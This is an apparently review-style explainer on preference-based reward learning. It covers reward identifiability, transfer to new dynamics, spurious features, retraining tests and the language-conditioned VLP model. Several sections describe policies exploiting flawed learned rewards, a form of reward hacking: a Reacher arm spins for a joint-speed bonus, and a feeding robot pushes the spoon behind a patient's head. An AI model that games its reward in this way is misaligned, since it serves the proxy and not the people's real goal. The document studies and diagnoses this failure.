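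Real datasets contain no empty clips, and comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. That constant is harmless if the task always lasts the same number of steps. If the agent can end the task early, a positive constant gives it a reason to prolong the task, and a negative one gives it a reason to finish quickly. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on clip length to future work.

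Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than error-free raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two scores are, whereas error-free labels show only which is higher. The scripted labels used in robot experiments are normally error-free. Suppose a gentle pull opens a drawer by 10 cm, a hard pull opens it by 20 cm, and a failed pull leaves it shut. Error-free labels cannot distinguish scores of 0, 1 and 3 for shut, 10 cm and 20 cm from scores of 0, 2 and 3, because the order is the same. If both kinds of pull always work, the agent should pull hard under either set of scores. On a sticky drawer where hard pulls fail half the time, a hard pull scores 1.5 on average, which beats the gentle pull's 1 under the first set but not its 2 under the second.

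Longer clips can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. For example, comparing two gentle pulls with one hard pull would distinguish these two sets of scores. In some environments such comparisons determine the reward up to its scale, while in others they determine little more than the order.

### The locked door

A transition that is impossible in training can become possible later. Suppose a robot learns its reward in a room with a locked door. It gets a reward of 1 for parking at a table. One candidate reward also gives +10 for passing through the door, another gives −10, and the two are otherwise identical.

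The robot never passes through the door in training, so no clip shows it doing so. Each clip gets the same score under both candidate rewards, which makes the predicted probability for each comparison and the loss the same too. Collecting more labels from that room would not distinguish the two rewards.

Suppose someone unlocks the door. An agent trained on the first candidate goes through it, and an agent trained on the second stays in the room and stops at the table. If −10 was correct, the first agent gets −10 when it could have had 1, a shortfall of 11. If +10 was correct, the second agent gets 1 when it could have had 10, a shortfall of 9. Both reward models had perfect label accuracy in training and would have produced the right policy there.

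The theorems assume that raters compare clips of everything that can happen. In practice the clips come from the agent's own behaviour, so if the agent never tries an unlocked door, the comparisons provide no more information than if the door were locked. The clips also omit the states beyond the door, so the labels are just as uninformative if the robot gets its +10 or −10 for being in the next room rather than for stepping through the doorway.

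### When the outcomes of actions change

For some data sources, a much smaller change than an unlocked door can be enough. Skalse and colleagues proved that the learned reward can be essentially unconstrained in a new environment, under these conditions:

- The data source can't detect S′-redistribution under the training dynamics.
- The reward is allowed to depend on the state that an action leads to, and its size has no limit.
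- The new dynamics give the action in question different outcome probabilities from the old ones.

For every state and action that meets the last condition, and for any value you choose, some reward fits the training data perfectly and averages that value under the new dynamics. Suppose the drawer opens on 50% of pulls in training and on 60% in the new setting, and the true reward averages 1 in training. A reward of *x* for opening and *y* for sticking has the same average in training but averages −5 in the new setting if 0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = −5, which gives x = −29 and y = 31. Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so a solution exists for any target average.

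Skalse and Abate extended this result. Under the same conditions, if the dynamics differ even slightly in a single state, a reward that fits the data may have the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. They also measured how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. Whatever the true reward is, some pairs of rewards that fit the data are at distance 1 in the new environment.

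In their example, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to end up directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right, including diagonal ones. Another gives −1 for a move directly right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either reward. If the grid stops being slippery, trying to go right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so an agent maximising the first reward goes right and one maximising the second goes left.

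These theorems cover demonstrations by optimal experts and by the two standard models of imperfect experts. They don't cover the noisy comparisons in the table, because a rater can compare the possible outcomes of an action directly. A reward model fitted to enough comparisons is therefore at risk mainly from transitions that no clip showed, as with the door, and less from a change in how often familiar outcomes occur.

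Even for demonstrations, the result depends on which reward functions are allowed. If the reward can depend only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution cannot change it, and the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and Abate point out that this restriction helps only if the true reward also has that form.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies that restricted case, in which the reward depends only on the state and action. Its experts prefer better actions but keep some randomness. One expert's behaviour then determines the reward up to potential shaping. Because the reward cannot depend on the next state, shaping has to use the next state's average potential, and that average depends on the environment's dynamics. A change to the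 reward that leaves the expert's behaviour the same in one environment may therefore alter it in another.

When is exact transfer possible? In earlier work, the same two researchers had shown that a reward transfers exactly to all the dynamics in a region around some point if and only if the data determine it up to an added constant. A single expert can't achieve this unless the possible rewards are limited further, for instance to rewards that depend on the state alone. Two experts with the same reward can, if their environments satisfy

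$$\mathrm{rank}\,\big[\,E-\gamma P_0,\;\; E-\gamma P_1\,\big] = 2|\mathcal{S}|-1$$

Here |S| is the number of states, P₀ and P₁ are the transition probability matrices of the two environments, and the matrix E assigns each state's potential to every action available in that state. Each block spans the reward changes that are undetectable in one environment. The condition holds when adding a constant to the reward is the only change undetectable in both.

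This condition assumes that the algorithm knows each expert's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, it can only find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example of how badly such a reward can fail. The true reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, the next state is bad 75% of the time, whatever the agent does. In the second, it is bad 25% of the time, except that one action in the bad state raises this probability by a small amount β.

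Since actions barely matter in either environment, both experts act almost at random. They would do the same if the good and bad states were swapped, so the negative of the true reward also fits their behaviour. The first expert is optimal under this reversed reward, and the second falls short of optimal by an amount that shrinks with β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet in a new environment where actions matter, the policy that is optimal under the reversed reward earns about 4.81 less true reward than the best policy, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would total 10.

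The rank condition is a yes-or-no test, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle θ that measures how different the changes hidden by the two environments are. If both experts are within δ of optimal under the learned reward, the policy trained on it falls short in any new environment by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where η and σ are constants that depend on the experts' randomness and the set of allowed rewards. At 10 degrees this bound is about 66 times as loose as at 90 degrees. In the example above, the angle shrinks towards zero with β, which is why passing the rank test meant so little.

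One experiment used a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further than it meant to go. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. With stronger winds, the two environments differed more, and the learned rewards transferred better both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

The numerical guarantee is much weaker than the experiment suggests. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a standard model of the experts' randomness with a weight of 1, just two of the factors in the bound multiply to about two trillion. The experts would have to be almost perfectly optimal under the learned reward for the bound to be useful. It is a worst-case bound, and the researchers leave open how far it can be tightened.

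Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that any change can ruin transfer, because the two results allow different rewards. In the drawer example, a change from 50% to 60% required rewards of −29 and 31, and the smaller change from 50% to 51% would require −299 and 301. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude such cases by limiting the size of rewards and not letting them depend on the outcome of an action.

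### Choosing the environments

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a fixed set of environments that share one hidden reward. In each round, their algorithm picks an environment and receives a batch of expert demonstrations there. It first cycles through all the environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal the most about the parts that are still uncertain.

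After *n* rounds of *m* demonstrations each, the largest shortfall in any environment in the set is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent components of the reward that the environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the opening phase. The corresponding bound for cycling through the environments forever has the number of environments in place of d_U, so choosing helps most when there are many environments that reveal much the same things.

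The guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, and the expert to be optimal with a known degree of randomness. A suboptimal expert adds an error proportional to its shortfall. The opening phase can take up at most half the rounds, and the batches can't be too large.

In a test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing environments from the start took 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through them achieved with 100. That version skipped the opening phase, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The version with the opening phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

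The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes can still be informative, because an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same.

Villin and colleagues proved a similar bound for environments outside the set, with an extra term for the parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce that term. For example, if the door is locked in every environment in the set, the value of passing through it stays unknown.

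All of these guarantees concern demonstrations in small simulated worlds with a limited number of states, but varying the environment should help with comparisons too. Suppose the door is unlocked and a rater compares a clip of the robot passing through it with a clip of the robot standing still, which has a reward of 0. If the true reward for passing through is +10, the rater prefers the first clip with a probability of 99.995%, and if it is −10, with a probability of 0.005%. A single label would therefore almost certainly show which reward is correct, which even a million labels from the locked room could not do.

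### Which of the fitting rewards an algorithm returns

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that most popular methods return an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and treat it as the true one. When new data aren't available, they propose choosing the policy whose worst shortfall, over all the rewards that fit, is as small as possible. They also object that the test by Skalse and colleagues shows only whether the fitting rewards can lead to different results, not how much the difference matters.

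We can apply their proposal to the unlocked door, assuming that the reward for passing through lies between −10 and 10. Going through risks a shortfall of 11 and parking at the table risks 9, so parking is safer. If the robot may choose at random, it does better by going through 45% of the time, which limits the expected shortfall to 4.95 whichever reward is true. Few people would want a robot that chooses at random, but the limit is still useful to the developer. An expected shortfall of up to 4.95 is large when parking earns 1, so the developer should get more data before using the robot there. Lazzati and Metelli's own algorithm covers only comparisons between two given policies, so finding the safest policy in a new environment would need another method.

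The worst case may also be unlikely. Skalse and Abate note that the learned reward will probably be close to the true one if the true reward is probably simple, the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards, and the data can separate the simple rewards from each other. The locked-door data can't separate +10 from −10, and the two are equally simple. An algorithm biased towards small rewards would assign 0 and send the robot to the table, which is sensible only if nothing important lies behind the door.

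A neural network fitted to the labels from the locked room will also give some score to passing through the door. No rater expressed a preference about this, so the score depends on the network's design and training, and on whatever the open doorway resembles in the clips.

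## Features that accompany preferred behaviour by coincidence

The clips also leave the reason for a preference ambiguous when the behaviour that matters always appears together with something else. A spurious feature accompanies preferred behaviour in the training data but isn't the reason for the preference. A reward model that relies on such a feature can rank every training pair correctly and still give wrong rewards as soon as one appears without the other.

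Suppose a robot opens drawers by pulling the handle, and its reward is *ax* + *bz*, where *x* is how far the drawer is open and *z* is how far the gripper has moved back from the cabinet, both in units of 10 cm. Raters care only about the drawer, so *b* should be 0. But while the gripper holds the handle, *x* equals *z*, so the reward is (*a* + *b*)*x*. Setting (*a*, *b*) to (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) therefore gives identical rewards and the same loss. If ordinary training starts both weights at zero, it changes them by equal amounts, so they end up equal.

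The robot now faces a drawer that springs open when pushed, and the person still wants it open. Pushing it leaves the gripper 10 cm closer to the cabinet and the drawer open by 20 cm, which scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with weights of 0.5 per 10 cm. Moving the gripper back 20 cm without touching the drawer scores 1, so the model ranks the useless movement higher. The model makes the same mistake with the old drawer, where backing 60 cm away while it is shut scores 3 and pulling it fully open scores 2. No clip showed a robot letting go, so the labels never penalised moving away without opening the drawer.

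Comparisons are a slow way to find such errors. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If any one of 20 features could be the reason for the preferences, even ideal comparisons halve the list each time, so finding the right one takes at least five. Ordinary pairs differ in many features at once, so they rule out fewer. The theorems that favour comparisons assume an unlimited number of them, but if two features always favour the same clip, no number of comparisons can separate them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, call comparisons far less informative than demonstrations. They also asked users which of seven driving features had decided the choice, an answer that can add up to 2.8 bits.

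A feature that coincides with preferred behaviour in one task often stops doing so in another. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives an example in which each question lists four foods from one group and one from another, and the right answer is the odd one out. If the four are always fruits in training, picking the food that isn't a fruit always gives the right answer. With four vegetables and a sauce, that rule doesn't distinguish the sauce from the vegetables, and with four vegetables and a fruit, it rules out the right answer. Reward models trained on one food group did poorly on the others, often no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and the paper gives this kind of rule as the likely reason.

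### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022; presented at ICLR 2023) as the first systematic study of the problem. They define reward misidentification as learning a reward that has low error on test pairs but produces poor behaviour when a policy maximises it.

In Reacher, one of the three main tasks, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers took an expert policy for each task and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce trajectories of very different quality. They gave every pair of trajectories a scripted label, fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a policy on that model for a million steps.

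| Task | Label accuracy, 780 labels | Policy success, 780 labels | Label accuracy, 52,326 labels | Policy success, 52,326 labels | Policy success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 93.9% | 4.0% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 89.1% | 5.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 86.9% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A policy can also fail because reinforcement learning didn't find the behaviour that the reward favours. To check this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score the failing policy and the successful one. The failing policy scored higher in all three tasks (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher, with the larger dataset), so the problem was the learned reward, not reinforcement learning.

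The Reacher arm folded up and spun because the reward model had learned a small positive weight on joint speed. In the training clips, faster joints went with slightly higher reward. A spinning arm moves much faster than any arm in the clips, so even a small weight adds up to more than the reward for reaching the target. The true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, so speed is a distractor. When Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the reward model's input, the Reacher policies improved almost in proportion to the number removed.

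Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the learned reward used a relevant feature in the wrong way. Let *d* be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A correct reward for distance would be −|*d*|. Most of the clips show the spoon in front of the face, where −|*d*| equals *d*. A reward of *d* therefore fits the clips almost as well. At 20 cm behind the mouth, however, the correct reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

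Simulated raters who chose partly at random got just under 3% of labels wrong. Reward models fitted to these labels had test accuracy at least as high as models fitted to perfect labels, but the policies trained with them were much worse. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training clips than the reward learned from perfect labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165, where 0 is a perfect match). On the behaviour that the policies later learned, it was further from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

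Missing information had an even larger effect. When the Feeding reward model received no data about the food, although the labels still depended on it, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy that lacked the same data but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the table, probably because this comparison used a larger network. In Reacher, larger networks didn't reliably help.)

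HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, was an exception. With 52,326 labels, the learned reward scored the good policy above the bad one, so the bad policy came from a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues note that the true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly. In Itch Scratching, by contrast, a proper scratch combines contact, movement and limited force. Success rose sharply when they gave the model a direct signal that a scratch had occurred.

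All of these policies were trained on the task that supplied the labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about new tasks. That evidence is still unfavourable, because if training alone can move a policy outside the range where the coincidence holds, a new task can start outside it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved and adds raters' stated reasons to address it.

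### Why retraining is a stricter test than accuracy

Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so they contain the same coincidences, and a reward model that relies on one still scores well. Accuracy is also an average over pairs, whereas policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest reward. Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 behaviours perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. A policy that maximises its reward will choose the worst behaviour, even though the model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly (all but 999 of 499,500).

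Such errors can also go unnoticed when the reward is judged by the policy trained alongside it, because that policy learned from a reward that changed as new labels came in. A new policy learns only from the final version. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward can't be used to train a new policy, the method has learned a policy and used the reward as an aid. In their HalfCheetah experiment, training the original policy for longer made the reward worse for new ones. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each.

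The design of the reward model also mattered. In a second experiment, an agent on a 20-by-20 grid earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original policy seldom left that room, so the labels barely constrained the scores outside it, and a network sometimes gave an outside cell the highest score. With a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the original, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy at least matched the original. The original policies performed about equally well either way, so testing only those would not have revealed the difference.

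Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, the average of five networks has a little under half the error of a single one, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the true rewards. Averaging wouldn't help much with a spurious feature that fits all the training data, because all five networks would probably learn it. McKinney and colleagues warn that remedies from such small experiments may not work at a larger scale. In an even simpler grid, training the original policy for longer did not clearly harm new policies.

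More recent work shows that a partly learned reward can still work when a new policy is trained on it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) started with a flawed hand-written reward and learned a correction from comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy. They repeated the retraining test in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, and the new policies came close to the best possible result in all three. With much longer training, the pandemic policy improved further but the glucose policy got worse. They recommend training a new policy for as long as the policies used during the repair. Their result narrows the 2023 finding but does not overturn it, because part of the reward was a hand-written formula.

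Retraining can also miss a spurious feature. If the robot's gripper can't let go of the handle, no policy trained on that drawer will reveal that the model rewards the gripper's movement rather than the drawer's. Researchers have to test the model on the new task, or at least in a setting where the gripper can move without the drawer.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a language model's training results can degrade significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. But benchmark accuracy predicted results well for best-of-N sampling, in which the developer generates several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This method only selects from answers the language model already gives, so it probably encounters the reward model's worst errors less often.

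*R-Align* compares two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracy was 74.1% and 74.7% on one benchmark and 87.9% and 88.5% on another. A policy trained with the first kept improving, while one trained with the second collapsed even as its reward kept rising. The paper measures how often a correct choice came with a wrong reason, such as choosing a sympathetic reply to an upset user because it had bullet points. On the first benchmark, this happened in 40.0% of correct choices for the first model and 59.0% for the second. More capable models generally had lower rates, down to 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. This figure deserves little weight because Gemini 3 Pro also prepared the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. A model's written reason may also differ from what determined its choice.

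### Whether more varied data removes the problem

If the failure comes from a coincidence in the training data, removing the coincidence should fix it. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used language-model answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but on pairs where the two qualities tended to conflict, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so this is a realistic problem.

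More labels can in principle overcome any correlation short of a perfect one, but the price rises steeply. In linear regression with two features whose correlation is ρ, the amount of data needed to estimate each weight with a given precision is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

When two features in a linear regression are correlated, estimating their separate effects takes more data than if they were uncorrelated. For the same precision, it takes 1.7 times as much at a correlation of 0.63, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, no amount of data can separate their effects. Reward models are more complicated than linear regressions, but they have the same difficulty.

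A dataset can also have many more labels without being much more varied. Tien and colleagues' largest dataset had 67 times as many labels as their smallest, but the labels came from pairing up only about eight times as many trajectories (324 instead of 40). All of these trajectories came from an expert with random actions mixed in, and few put the spoon behind the patient's head. When some labels were wrong, adding more labels seemed to make the policies worse, although the share of errors stayed about the same.

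Adding clips of the failing policy did not fix it in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues, although such clips should be more useful because they show the mistake itself. In each of 50 rounds, they added ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and against the earlier data, and updated the reward and the policy. The policies stayed poor even though test error stayed low. Each round may have corrected one error, after which the policy exploited another.

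Variation works better when it is chosen to break the coincidence, at least if the possible features are known. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) consider a delivery robot that has to learn which surfaces a person wants it to avoid. Their algorithm takes several rewards that fit the person's answers so far and plans the best route under each. It then alters the map, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find a version on which comparing two of these routes would be most informative. In three simulated domains, the learned rewards reached correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true ones, while a method confined to one environment levelled off at around 0.6. Choosing environments at random usually did worse than choosing them deliberately.

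In a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task, the median correlation was 0.97 for a table-top task and 0.78 for navigation. With random environments it was 0.75 and 0.57, though the table-top difference wasn't statistically significant. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features listed in advance, so it can't separate preferred behaviour from a coincidental feature that nobody listed. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes an easier way to add variation, with a similar limit. It copies a labelled pair, swaps the values of features the user considers unimportant, and keeps the label.

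Some features are hard to separate from the preferred behaviour because the two rarely occur apart. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers are rarely both complete and short, because a complete answer usually takes more words. Varied data also can't make up for a missing input, such as the food data in Feeding.

A goal can also coincide with one kind of situation in the training data. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the reward model the rater's goal, either helpfulness or harmlessness, as an input. When the training data paired helpfulness only with ordinary requests and harmlessness only with requests meant to provoke harmful answers, the model did well on new examples of those pairings. Its accuracy fell to just below 55% when the goals were swapped, and two network designs meant to prevent this did no better. Accuracy recovered as the training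 data included more of the swapped pairings. Giving a reward model the goal as an input is therefore not enough for it to apply that goal to other kinds of request if each goal appears with only one kind in training.

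## Conditioning the preference on a description of the task

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's goal input had only two values, helpfulness and harmlessness. Using a written instruction instead makes it possible to specify goals that weren't in the training data. If a reward model has learned from other tasks what "close" and "drawer" mean, it might correctly score trajectories for "close the drawer" without any labels for that task. Conditioning on an instruction *l* changes the score of a trajectory τ from R(τ) to R(τ, *l*) and leaves the Bradley–Terry formula the same.

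### Rewards that take a command

Fu and colleagues explained why a reward conditioned on language should transfer better than a policy, though they cite work from 2015 and 2018 that had already conditioned rewards this way. For the command "go to the fruit bowl", the reward can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while a policy that turns the command directly into movements needs a different plan for each house.

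Their network received the command and four small images, one for each compass direction, with each pixel labelled by the type of object it showed. They trained it by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The algorithm computes the best policy under the current reward, then raises the reward for what the expert did more often than that policy and lowers it for what the expert did less often. The data covered 1,413 navigation and pick-and-place tasks in 76 simulated houses, with ten demonstrations per training task.

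| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, known houses | New tasks, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Policy copied from the expert | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward fitted to the true reward values | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The new tasks recombined familiar objects and places, so the commands contained no new words. Even so, the agent succeeded more than four times as often in new houses with the learned reward as with the copied policy. One common error was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

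The two reward rows assume a planner that knows each house's layout exactly. With ordinary trial-and-error learning instead, the learned reward's success rate in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%. Poor exploration explains much of this drop, because even the reward fitted to the true values reached only 9.2%. But when Fu and colleagues added a shaping term to guide exploration, success rose to 57.5% with the fitted reward and only to 14.9% with the learned one. They suspect that small errors in the learned reward mislead an agent that hasn't yet found the large reward at the goal.

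### How VLP gets its labels

VLP, the preference model that Liu and colleagues trained on Meta-World, applies the same idea to comparisons. It scores one video at a time, in four steps:

1. It samples eight frames. CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions, turns each frame into a list of vectors, one per patch of the image, and turns the instruction into another list.
2. Self-attention layers let the vectors within each list influence each other.
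3. Cross-attention connects the lists. For each image patch, the network works out how relevant each part of the instruction is and mixes the text vectors in those proportions. It also does this in the other direction.
4. The network averages each list, joins the two averages and converts them into a score.

The model predicts which of two videos is better by putting their scores for the same instruction into the Bradley–Terry formula.

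No person compares any videos. For each of the 50 Meta-World tasks, Liu and colleagues recorded 32 runs of a scripted expert, 32 that stopped halfway and 32 of random movement, for 4,800 in total. In a half-finished run of opening a drawer, the arm grasps the handle but doesn't pull. GPT-4V wrote many wordings of each instruction. Three rules then supply the labels:

| Comparison | Instruction | Label |
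|---|---|---|
| Two videos of the same task | That task's | The more competent run wins |
| Two videos of the same task | Another task's | Tie |
| Videos of two different tasks | One of the two | The video of the named task wins |

Under the third rule, random flailing in the named task beats an expert run of any other task. Training minimises a weighted sum of cross-entropy losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{within}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} + 0.5\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross},1} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross},2}\big)$$

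The last two terms compare each of the two videos from the first term with a video of another task.

The labels take no extra work only because Meta-World comes with a scripted expert for every task and a signal that shows when the gripper is near the object. To repeat this in a real kitchen, somebody would have to supply runs of known quality for dozens of tasks.

On the five held-out tasks, VLP's labels agreed with the scripted ones on 97.4% of pairs. P-IQL, which fits a reward to the labels and trains a policy on it, had an average success rate of 71.0% with VLP's labels and 62.9% with scripted ones. Two algorithms that don't use a reward model gained less. IPL rose from 55.2% with scripted labels to 57.5% with VLP's, and CPL rose from 78.0% to 83.8%. VLP's labels were identical to the scripted ones on two of the five tasks, so the gains come entirely from the other three.

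The team also compared VLP with earlier vision-language rewards, most of which score how well a video matches a text or a picture of the goal. They converted those scores into preference labels and trained policies with P-IQL.

| Source of labels | Label accuracy, five tasks | Policy success, five tasks | Label accuracy, Faucet Close | Policy success, Faucet Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP | 97.4% | 71.0% | 100% | 51.1% |
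| R3M | 85.0% | 60.4% | 98% | 58.0% |
| VIP | 66.8% | 51.9% | 100% | 51.1% |
| LIV | 62.2% | 51.9% | 97% | 62.3% |
| VLM-RM | 59.8% | 56.7% | 25% | 57.3% |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 53.6% | 38% | 60.2% |
| RoboCLIP | 52.4% | 53.4% | 63% | 62.1% |

The VLM-RM results are from the better of its two settings. VLP had the best labels and the best policies on average, but it was also the only model here trained on Meta-World, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of its three rules. RoboCLIP's labels were barely more accurate than chance, yet the policies trained on them succeeded 53.4% of the time, so much of the success in this test doesn't depend on good labels. On Faucet Close, VLM-RM mislabelled three quarters of the pairs, and its policy still did slightly better than the one trained on perfect labels, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

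### What the 97.4% measures

The held-out tasks were pressing a button, closing a door, closing a drawer, closing a faucet and opening a window. The training tasks included pressing a button from above, opening a door, opening a drawer and closing a window, so at least four of the five held-out tasks closely resembled a training task. As in the houses, the model mostly had to recombine familiar verbs and objects.

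Similar training tasks can't explain all of the accuracy on new tasks, though. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with Meta-World's standard split, which holds out both locking and unlocking a door. Accuracy was 100% on each of those two tasks and 97.0% over all five held-out tasks. In ManiSkill2, another simulator, they trained on only eight tasks and still got 97.9% on three new ones.

With 100 pairs per task, 97.4% accuracy means 13 errors out of 500. Such high accuracy after so few training tasks is another sign that expert, half-finished and random runs are easy to tell apart. For the policy experiments, the team also sorted each task's trajectories into two clusters by similarity and compared clips from opposite clusters, which probably removed many close comparisons.

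They also changed the colour of the object in the instruction. Accuracy was 97.0% whether the colour was right or wrong, which they interpret as strong generalisation across colours. But a model that ignores colour words would give the same result. Ignoring them is harmless in a scene with one drawer, because a wrong colour can only be a mistake in the instruction. In a scene with a red drawer and a blue one, a model that ignored colour would reward the wrong drawer half the time.

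The tests of VLP don't show whether it uses the instruction, because none of them removes the language input. The closest test drops the cross-task comparisons, and doing so barely affected accuracy within tasks. When the instruction is to shut the drawer, maps of the model's attention show high weights on the drawer's edges, but a model could attend to the drawer without distinguishing "shut" from "open".

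The test for ties is the best evidence that the full VLP model responds to the instruction, because its preferences weaken when the instruction belongs to a different task. A perfect tie has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and VLP's average loss on pairs with another task's instruction was 0.705. That corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.31 between the two scores, or a 58% preference for one clip. Without the cross-task comparisons, the loss was 0.775, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.82, or a 69% preference.

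They may not be very strong under the right instruction either. Liu and colleagues report an average loss of 0.555 over the three kinds of comparison. If this is a plain average, the loss on the other two kinds is about 0.48, which means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of only 62%. It ranks the answers correctly, but their scores are close together.

### When a tie is the wrong label

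The tie rule assumes that if a robot isn't doing the named task, it doesn't matter what it does instead. This is a reasonable approximation for unrelated tasks, but false in at least three situations.

The tasks may be opposites. For example, an expert run and a half-finished run of opening a drawer might be compared under the instruction "close the drawer". The expert run ends with the drawer open and the half-finished run ends with it shut, so the half-finished run is clearly better, but under the rule the two are tied.

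The two tasks may also share a first step. In Meta-World, the arm pushes a coffee mug in one task and pulls it in another. Reaching the mug is progress towards either, so a half-finished pull is a better start on pushing than random flailing. The third situation is a shared preference, the kind Lin and Brown studied. If one arm hits the cabinet and another doesn't, the second is better under any instruction, but the tie label trains the model to be indifferent between them.

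The cross-task rule can also produce the wrong preference. Suppose the instruction is again "close the drawer". A random run of the closing task starts with the drawer open and probably leaves it open, while a half-finished run of the opening task leaves it shut. The rule ranks the first run higher because it comes from the named task.

These errors affect a small share of the training pairs, since most pairs of tasks have little in common, but they affect exactly the pairs the model needs to learn to distinguish two goals in the same scene. Labels based on the final state of the objects would avoid most of these errors, but would require knowing that state. The tie rule also has to stay weak. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced within-task accuracy from 97.4% to 85.8%, perhaps because it pulled together scores that should differ. Dropping the rule reduced within-task accuracy only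 slightly, to 95.4%, but reduced cross-task accuracy from 91.7% to 74.1%.

### Closing a drawer after learning to open one

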